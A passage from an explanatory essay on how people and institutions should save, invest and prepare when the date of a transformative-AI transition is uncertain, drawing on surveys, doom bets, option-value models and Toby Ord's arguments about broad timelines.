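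Russett et al. (1994), in *Did Americans Expectations of Nuclear-War Reduce Their Savings*, also found that expecting nuclear war had a significant negative effect on American saving in much of the period from 1948 to 1993. Slemrod wrote in *Post-War Capital Accumulation and the Threat of Nuclear War* (1982) that he did not view such tests of saving over time as conclusive. Together the studies make it plausible that fear of catastrophe lowers saving, as the two-period example predicts, but they do not reliably show by how much.

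### Workers who fear for their jobs

Many workers fear that AI will take their jobs but leave their savings more or less intact, which nobody expected of a nuclear war. In the two-period example, people with this fear would save more.

Surveys by the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston suggest the opposite. The bank added questions about AI to a national survey of about 1,300 household heads in December 2024 and again a year later. Over that year, the share of workers who feared losing their own job to AI rose from 5% to just over 10%, according to the Boston Fed's *Worker survey* (2026). Among workers with doctorates, it rose from zero to 14%. Of all workers, 60% expected AI to bring layoffs or lower employment in their industry.

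The share of workers who expected to save a smaller part of their earnings over the next year also rose, from 11% to 21%. In *How Concerns about Artificial Intelligence and Affordability Have Affected Workers’ Expectations*, Chapleau, Cooper and Hagler (2026) found that workers who feared losing their job to AI were about 8 percentage points more likely than others to expect to save a smaller share. The comparison adjusts for income and other differences, including whether people had already been saving less.

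Chapleau and colleagues suggest that worried workers may already be short of money or expect to be soon. Someone who expects to lose their job within months has little time to build up savings and may have to live on what they have. Among workers in the 2025 survey who weren't worried about AI, those who said they could no longer afford what they had bought the year before were 13 percentage points more likely to expect to save less. Among those who were worried about AI, the difference was nearly twice as large.

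It's also unclear what people counted as saving. Chapleau and colleagues define it as income that people neither spend nor invest, so a worker who bought AI shares instead of adding to a bank account would count as saving less. The survey asked about plans, not bank balances, and fewer than 200 of the people surveyed over the two years can have been worried about losing their job to AI. The result is poor evidence that these workers expect money to stop mattering. Fear of unemployment is a simpler explanation that requires no belief in a singularity.

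A randomised experiment gives better evidence that forecasts of AI can change people's expectations. *Expecting job replacement by GenAI*, a paper published by the Bank for International Settlements, reports how people in the United States and Japan responded to estimates of how many jobs generative AI would replace. People in both countries revised their beliefs, but the consequences differed. In Japan, expecting more job replacement made people more willing to use AI at work and led them to expect more investment and higher inflation. Americans, especially educated ones, became more worried that employers would need fewer workers and less skill. Educated Americans also expected less investment, while the less educated expected more.

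These are changes in what people expect or say they would do, and a household that expects higher inflation may not change its spending. But they suggest that people who hear the same forecast may respond differently.

### Young mathematicians

In mathematics, where AI has advanced especially fast, many young researchers are reconsidering their careers. Three doctoral students at MIT, Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, surveyed 268 early-career mathematicians and published the results in October 2026. They asked whether the chance of staying in academic mathematics had risen or fallen "over the last couple of months". About 70% said it had fallen and 9% said it had risen (Romero 2026, *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will*). 77% felt less motivated to do research, and 10% felt more motivated.

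Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* reports that 81% had considered changing their plans because of AI, but only 8% had decided to do so. Some had already stopped talking about unfinished research because they feared a colleague would use AI to solve the problem first.

The 70% figure is the share of people who became more pessimistic, and it doesn't measure how much more pessimistic they became. Someone whose chance of staying fell from 95% to 90% counts the same as someone whose chance fell from 60% to 10%. People also chose whether to take part, and those upset about AI may have been more likely to answer. On the other hand, almost all the answers came in before 6 October, when OpenAI released hundreds of AI-generated results, so the mood may have worsened since.

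Young scientists also have reasons other than AI for leaving. *Before the Exodus?* surveyed 916 young biomedical scientists shortly after the United States changed its science funding in early 2025. Barely half said they were likely to stay in academia, down 22 percentage points from how they had felt six months earlier. Most of the mathematicians were also in the United States, so worries about funding may have contributed to their answers, although the fall they reported was more recent.

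A mathematician who doesn't expect a singularity may still want to leave the field if they believe that AI will take over mathematics and that universities will then hire fewer people. Firmly believing that a singularity is imminent would be a weaker reason to change careers, because AI would soon overtake people in most other intellectual jobs too. Leaving makes most sense for someone who expects AI to remain better at mathematics than at whatever they would do next.

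### Bets on the end of the world

Unlike a survey, a bet gives people a financial reason to say what they really think. But an ordinary bet on human extinction can't work, because if the pessimist wins, nobody is left to pay or collect.

The economist Bryan Caplan and Eliezer Yudkowsky solved this problem in 2017 by having the optimist pay first. Caplan gave Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky will pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if hostile AI has not ended the world before 1 January 2030. The world counts as surviving if there are still biological humans on the Earth's surface. Caplan explains in *Another End-of-the-World Bet* that this arrangement gives the pessimist extra money to spend before the end and the optimist a profit if the end doesn't come.

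The bet is in effect a 13-year loan at a real interest rate of about 5.5% a year, which Yudkowsky never has to repay if he is right. How much belief it reveals depends on how he values money in the future:

- If $100 in 2030 is worth as much to him as $100 in 2017, he gains on average only if the chance of doom is above 50%.
- If he discounts the future by 2% a year, he gains if the chance is above about 35%.
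- If he would otherwise borrow at more than 5.5% above inflation, he gains even if the chance is zero.

So Yudkowsky's acceptance alone doesn't establish that he thinks doom by 2030 is likely. The sum is also small enough that he might have accepted for the publicity. Caplan earns a good real return if Yudkowsky is alive, solvent and willing to pay in 2030.

Payment in advance helps the pessimist only if they spend the money. If Yudkowsky keeps the $100 in a bank so that he can repay Caplan, and the world ends in 2029, he will have gained nothing from being right. A larger bet would also need collateral, such as a house. A pessimist who borrowed against a house could live in it until the end and would have to repay the loan only if the world survived. But this is the same as an ordinary mortgage, which banks offer regardless of the borrower's views on AI.

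Caplan notes that none of Yudkowsky's many followers tried to make the same bet until Greg Colburn accepted one. This is only weak evidence that the others don't believe what they say, since anyone with good credit can borrow without Caplan's help.

Caplan has also bet against Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and thinks that AI may change the world economy dramatically but is unsure whether for better or worse. Under the terms described in *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Karnofsky wins $5,000 if such a change in either direction is plausible by the end of 2044. The bet tests their disagreement about how much AI will matter, but if Karnofsky gets paid only afterwards, the prize may be worth little to him. If growth has made him four times as rich, and satisfaction rises with the logarithm of wealth as in the saving example, $5,000 will be worth about as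 much to him as $1,250 is now. If the change is a catastrophe, he may not be able to collect.

### Selling the market short

According to the blog Strange Loop Canon, the economist Tyler Cowen has asked why people who are sure that AI will end the world don't act on that belief in financial markets. The obvious way would be to go *short*, which means selling borrowed shares and buying them back after prices fall.

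Like the bet on rising interest rates, this trade pays only if other investors see the danger in time. Suppose someone sells $100 of shares short until the end of 2030. If no catastrophe comes, shares rise by 30% and the seller loses $30. If investors see a catastrophe coming, shares fall by half and the seller gains $50, with some time left to spend it. If the catastrophe comes without warning, the seller dies before closing the trade and gains nothing.

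Someone who sees a 40% chance of catastrophe would need to be 90% sure that the market would fall first for a short sale to break even on average. At a 60% chance, they would need to be 40% sure. Below a 37.5% chance of catastrophe, the short sale loses money on average even if the market is certain to fall first. So even someone who sees a 20% chance of human extinction by the end of 2030 has no reason to sell the market short.

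These figures also make short selling look better than it is. AI capable enough to kill everyone would probably be very profitable first, so AI shares might double before they fell. If they doubled, a short seller would lose $100 on every $100 of shares sold, and the broker might close the trade long before the crash. Someone who expects highly capable AI to cause a catastrophe could therefore sensibly own AI shares today.

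Strange Loop Canon describes two common replies to Cowen. The first is that people who took AI seriously did act on their belief by buying Nvidia shares, and got rich. That is a fair answer to the charge of inaction, but it doesn't show that they expected a catastrophe, because optimists bought the same shares. The second is that nobody can trade on an event this unforeseeable, and that markets will always misprice it. That is a reason not to sell short, but it isn't a reason to avoid borrowing to spend now or saving less, since neither depends on how other investors price the event.

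Cowen's challenge is therefore stronger when applied to saving. In the two-period example without a pension, someone who is 90% sure that savings will be worthless should save 9% of their income instead of 50%. If they keep paying the same amount into a retirement account, they probably don't believe their own figure, or at least aren't acting on it. But someone who puts the chance at 20% should still save 44%, and a friend who saw their bank statements probably wouldn't notice the difference.

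## Acting well when the date is unknown

Someone who sees a 20% chance that a singularity will soon make money worthless should save only slightly less than other people. But the same 20% can be a strong reason to postpone an expensive building or to prepare a hospital for trouble. How confident people need to be before acting depends on whether they can undo the action, how long it takes, and how much harm each possible mistake would do.

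### When waiting pays

McDonald and Siegel (1986), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, showed that the business-school rule of investing when the expected benefits exceed the cost fails when a company can't get its money back and could invest later instead. A company that invests now gives up *option value*, the value of keeping a choice open until more is known.

In an earlier version of the paper, McDonald and Siegel (1982) give the example of a canal through the Everglades, a wetland in Florida. Building the canal would do permanent damage, but a government that decides not to build can change its mind next year. It should therefore build only if the benefits exceed the costs by a margin.

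Suppose a company is considering an office tower that costs 100. The tower is worth 130 if a singularity-style transition comes late, but only 60 if it comes early, because AI then empties the offices. At even odds the tower is worth 95 on average, so building now loses 5 on average. But if the company can wait two years and will know by then which case it is in, it can build only if the transition will be late, gaining 30, and otherwise lose nothing. A 50% chance of gaining 30 is worth 15 in two years, or about 13.6 today at a discount rate of 5%.

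Real information is less reliable. *Investment under Uncertainty* (Dixit and Pindyck, 1994) describes waiting as a way to get better but never complete information. If the evidence after two years pointed to the right case only 80% of the time, the option to wait would be worth 7.3. If it did so less than 57% of the time, the option would be worth nothing. *Broad Timelines* (2026), an essay by Toby Ord, an AI governance researcher at Oxford, argues that the uncertainty about AI will probably last until the events arrive. Anyone who agrees should expect to learn less from two years of waiting than the company in the example does.

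Waiting also has a cost. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck, 1990) gives the example of a factory that costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever. Widgets sell for $100 now, but next year the price will move permanently to either $150 or $50, with equal odds. Building now is worth $300 on average, while waiting a year and building only if the price rises is worth $386. But if the factory cost less than $642, building at once would be better, because the revenue lost by waiting would outweigh the benefit of avoiding a mistake.

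The opportunity may also disappear. In McDonald and Siegel's basic model, a project's value fluctuates randomly, and the investor should wait until it reaches *b*/(*b* − 1) times the cost. If the value has no trend, *b* is the positive solution of *b*(*b* − 1) = 2*r*/σ², where *r* is the interest rate and σ² is the variance of the yearly changes in value. If *r* and σ² are both 0.02, *b* is 2, so the investor should wait until the project is worth twice what it costs.

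If the project could become worthless before anyone builds it, the yearly chance of that happening acts like an addition to the interest rate. With a 10% chance, *r* becomes 0.12 and *b* becomes 4, so the investor should go ahead once the project is worth a third more than it costs. Someone who fears that a singularity will close off an opportunity should therefore wait less. But if the singularity would also ruin the finished project, the project is worth less to begin with.

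### When waiting is the mistake

Suppose a hospital would lose 100 if an early transition disrupted the computer systems it depends on. It can prevent the loss by spending 10 on staff training and backups, but only if it starts before the transition. If the chance of an early transition is 20%, the hospital avoids an expected loss of 20 by spending 10. It should prepare at any chance above 10%. Waiting two years for better information wouldn't help, because if the transition came early, the information would arrive too late.

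The table compares the two decisions.

| Chance of an early transition | Tower: gain from building now | Tower: gain from waiting two years | Hospital: gain from preparing now |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 26.5 | 25.9 | −5 |
| 20% | 16 | 21.8 | 10 |
| 50% | −5 | 13.6 | 40 |
| 80% | −26 | 5.4 | 70 |

Between 20% and 80%, the median date moves from late to early, but the company should still wait and the hospital should still prepare. The decisions do change between 5% and 20%, even though the median stays late. Two people who disagree about the median may therefore have a disagreement that doesn't affect what either should do.

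The hospital's 10% threshold depends on how bad each error would be. If the preparation worked only half the time, the hospital would need a 20% chance of an early transition to justify it. If the backups were also useful in ordinary power cuts, preparing might be worthwhile even if the hospital saw no chance of a transition.

Lead time matters too, because slow preparation may finish too late even if it starts today. Ord gives the example of a book, which he thinks takes about five years from the first plan to real influence. He sees a 1 in 5 chance that transformative AI arrives within that time, which reduces the book's expected value to 80% of what it would otherwise be. A 60% chance would reduce it to 40%, so a book that had its influence in time would need to do more than 2.5 times as much good as a quick project to be the better choice.

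A slow project also doesn't require all the money or effort at the start. *Time to Build, Option Value, and Investment Decisions* analyses projects that have a maximum construction rate and earn nothing until complete, but whose owners can adjust their spending as they learn more. For example, an author who has spent one year on a five-year book can still decide not to spend the other four.

### Whether early dates deserve extra weight

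People who want to influence how the transition goes have another reason to think about early dates, because their help may matter more if little time is left and few others have acted.

In a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project, Ord considered when people should do different kinds of work to reduce *existential risks*, which threaten humanity's survival or its long-term potential. He mostly argued for doing direct research later. People see distant threats poorly, so research on a specific danger might be worth less than a tenth as much now as it would be later. But recruiting people and building influence could be worth ten times as much if done early. Ord assumed that most of the risk from AI was 25 to 35 years away. A reader replied that if AI might arrive in either 10 or 50 years, and most safety research would happen after the first 20, each researcher would do a larger share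 of the work in the 10-year case.

Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, modelled that argument by comparing AI that arrives within 20 years with AI that arrives in the following 50. When nobody knows how hard a problem is, the chance of solving it rises roughly with the logarithm of the total work, so going from 10 researchers to 20 helps as much as going from 100 to 200. An extra year of work therefore helps ten times as much on a problem that will receive a tenth as much work overall.

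To compare work on the two problems, the model multiplies three ratios. The numbers are median estimates from small groups of researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute:

- AI was 0.22 times as likely to come early as late.
- Work done now was 1.5 times as relevant to early AI, because people can see it more clearly.
- Late AI would receive ten times as much work in total.

The product is 3.3, so extra work on early AI was about three times as valuable as extra work on late AI, even though early AI had only an 18% chance. But this assumes that work today doesn't lead to more work in future. A second model assumes instead that each field keeps growing exponentially from the work already put into it. The comparison then depends on how much work each problem has received so far. Late AI had received three times as much as early AI, which gives 0.22 × 3 = 0.66 and makes work on late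 AI about 1.5 times as valuable as work on early AI.

The estimates also varied so much that, in the first model, combining the lowest gives 0.12 and combining the highest gives 153. The model is a good reason not to dismiss a date just because it is unlikely, but a poor guide to how much extra weight to give it. Its early period also runs until 2035, which includes many of the dates people now argue about. Far more people work on AI safety now than in 2015.

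A commenter in the Effective Altruism Forum's discussion of *Broad Timelines* sees a 25% chance that AI fully automates AI research within 2.5 years and a 50% chance within five. The commenter thinks most people should focus on early dates, because it is easier to plan for a world that still resembles today's and because work aimed at early dates usually remains useful if the transition comes later. Ord agrees that direct work on AI safety is probably more neglected now than it will be later, and thinks this sometimes matters more than the chance that a slow project finishes too late.

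Funders face the same question when they decide how fast to spend. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* models this decision and concludes that funders should probably spend more now. It lists the FTX Foundation among the funders with a crucial role. The foundation's money disappeared when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, so a charity counting on it for later years would have been better off if it had already received and spent the grants.

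Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note, argues that the usual case for prioritising short timelines leaves out major considerations on the other side, including how good the future is likely to be. Suppose an extra researcher would raise the chance of avoiding disaster twice as much if AI comes early as if it comes late. If a rushed transition would lead to a future only half as good even when it avoided disaster, the researcher's contribution would be equally valuable in both cases.

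### What an early bet can cost

Some people who bet on an early date give up more than money. Suppose a student can either drop out to do urgent work on AI safety or first finish a four-year doctorate. Dropping out achieves 3 units of good if the transition comes within four years and 1 if it comes later. Finishing first achieves 0 in the early case and 4 in the late one. The urgent work counts three times as much if the transition is early, but the student should still drop out only if the chance of an early transition is above 50%. At 20%, dropping out achieves 1.4 on average and finishing achieves 3.2.

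A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Broad Timelines* points out that a student who gives up a career to stop superintelligence can do it only once. If the university allows a year's leave, the student can return, and so needs less confidence in the forecast to go.

Fear of regret can distort these choices in both directions. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), an interview by Robert Wiblin, Ord says that people imagine how foolish they would feel if AI made years of their work obsolete, but that this feeling doesn't make the decision to do that work wrong. Cotton-Barratt described the opposite fear, that twenty years spent preparing for an early arrival with a 1% chance will almost certainly look like a waste afterwards. People may therefore avoid such work even when it is worth doing.

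A false alarm can also make people stop listening to a whole movement. Cotton-Barratt warned in 2015 that if work on scenarios where AI arrives early seemed to express confidence in an early date, it could make people less willing to listen when AI did come. Ord expects some of this after 2027, because many journalists reported the scenario *AI 2027* as a precise prediction. He says most people treat a named year as the time when they can start complaining that nothing has happened. He suggests telling policymakers that leading forecasters can't rule out transformative AI before 2030 and think it will probably come before 2040. This message is harder to discredit than a single year, though it is also harder to remember.

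Slow-growing work suffers most if everyone prepares for an early date. In 2009, Ord co-founded Giving What We Can, whose members donate part of their income to charity. More than 10,000 people have since joined. He almost didn't write his book *The Precipice* because he thought AGI might be too close, and he now meets people who work on major risks because they read it. These examples are encouraging, but both come from years in which no transition arrived, so slow work was bound to look good.

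A company that expects the singularity soon may bring it closer by joining the AI race because it expects to be safer than its rivals. That would leave less time for people whose work takes longer.

### Three policies

Someone who doesn't know the date can plan for the median date, spread effort across dates, or commit in advance to act if specified signs appear. The table applies these policies to the hospital, with a 20% chance of an early transition. It also assumes that half the spending prevents 70% of the loss, and that the sign gives a false alarm in a quarter of cases where the transition is late.

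| Policy | Expected cost |
| --- | --- |
| Bet on the median, which is late, and do nothing | 20 |
| Spread effort, with half the preparation now | 11 |
| Prepare fully now | 10 |
| Wait for a sign that appears in time in 80% of early cases | 7.6 |
| Wait for a sign that appears in time in 50% of early cases | 13 |

Waiting for a sign beats preparing now only if the sign appears in time in at least two thirds of early cases.

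The same policies work differently for people and institutions. A 30-year-old accountant and a university might both share Ord's forecast, which has a median of 2038 and gives a 1 in 5 chance of a transition within five years. If both plan for the median date, the accountant saves enough to last until 2038, and the university builds a laboratory that will pay for itself by then. Neither has a plan for a transition in 2029. If the transition still hasn't come by 2060, the accountant is 64 and has no savings.

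Planning only for the most likely period can also be a poor bet. According to Ord, Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast in March implied a 28% chance that transformative AI would arrive in the current US presidential term and a 35% chance that it would arrive in the next one. A plan that worked only for the next term would have had a 65% chance of failing.

Median forecasts also change, as the Metaculus one has. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* recounts swings in expert opinion. A university that followed them might have cancelled its laboratory in early 2025, revived it later that year and cancelled it again in early 2026. Planning around the median is reasonable for decisions that are easy to reverse, such as a one-year software contract.

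The wide range of current forecasts favours spreading effort across several possible dates. The university can teach short courses for people whose jobs are changing now and still fund research that will take 15 years. The accountant can hold several kinds of savings but can't divide a career in the same way, because half a law degree and half a nursing degree don't qualify anyone for either job. Ord recommends that individuals specialise, while governments and the AI safety community make sure that somebody is preparing for each plausible period. A person with a rare chance to build an institution over ten years should take it, even though AI might arrive first.

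This requires someone to know what everyone else is doing. Ord thinks people who work on AI safety already hedge strongly against early dates, perhaps too strongly, but he admits it is hard to see the whole portfolio. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum disagrees, arguing that most research on problems other than alignment rests on an unstated assumption that there will be plenty of time. The accountant has little chance of finding out which period is neglected if specialists can't tell this about their own field.

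Ord uses a volcano to illustrate advance commitment. Some experts say it may erupt within a year, and others say it will take ten years or more. The nearby town can't build earthworks in time for an eruption next year, so it needs an evacuation plan that starts when signs of an eruption appear. But it should also begin the earthworks now, because it will be too late to build them by then. Similarly, the accountant might decide to start retraining if the firm halves its intake of junior staff, and the university might shift money to short courses if its graduates' employment falls by a fifth in a year. Both should save some money beforehand, since neither retraining nor new courses can begin without it.

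This policy fails if responding takes longer than the warning allows. Ord says in the interview that self-improving AI might compress five years of progress into one, without the smaller accidents that would otherwise have alerted people. If the accountant needs two years to retrain, a sign that appears six months before the job disappears is of little use.

The sign can be hard to recognise. Ord compares people who expect AGI to hikers climbing towards a cloud. From below they can see exactly where it is, but as the mist thickens around them they can't agree on when they entered it. "Act when AGI arrives" is therefore a bad rule. Employment figures are much easier to check, but they may fall for other reasons or change only after it is too late to act. Ord similarly defends his vague definition of transformative AI by arguing that people would still have to guess how a precise milestone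 relates to the event they care about.

People may also find reasons to ignore the sign when it comes. Anthropic wrote its threshold for AI-accelerated progress in advance, but also judged for itself whether it had met that threshold. A university can make its commitment harder to escape by naming an outsider to judge the sign and setting aside money that can be spent only on the agreed response. The accountant can ask a friend to check the firm's hiring each year, but nobody can force the accountant to retrain.
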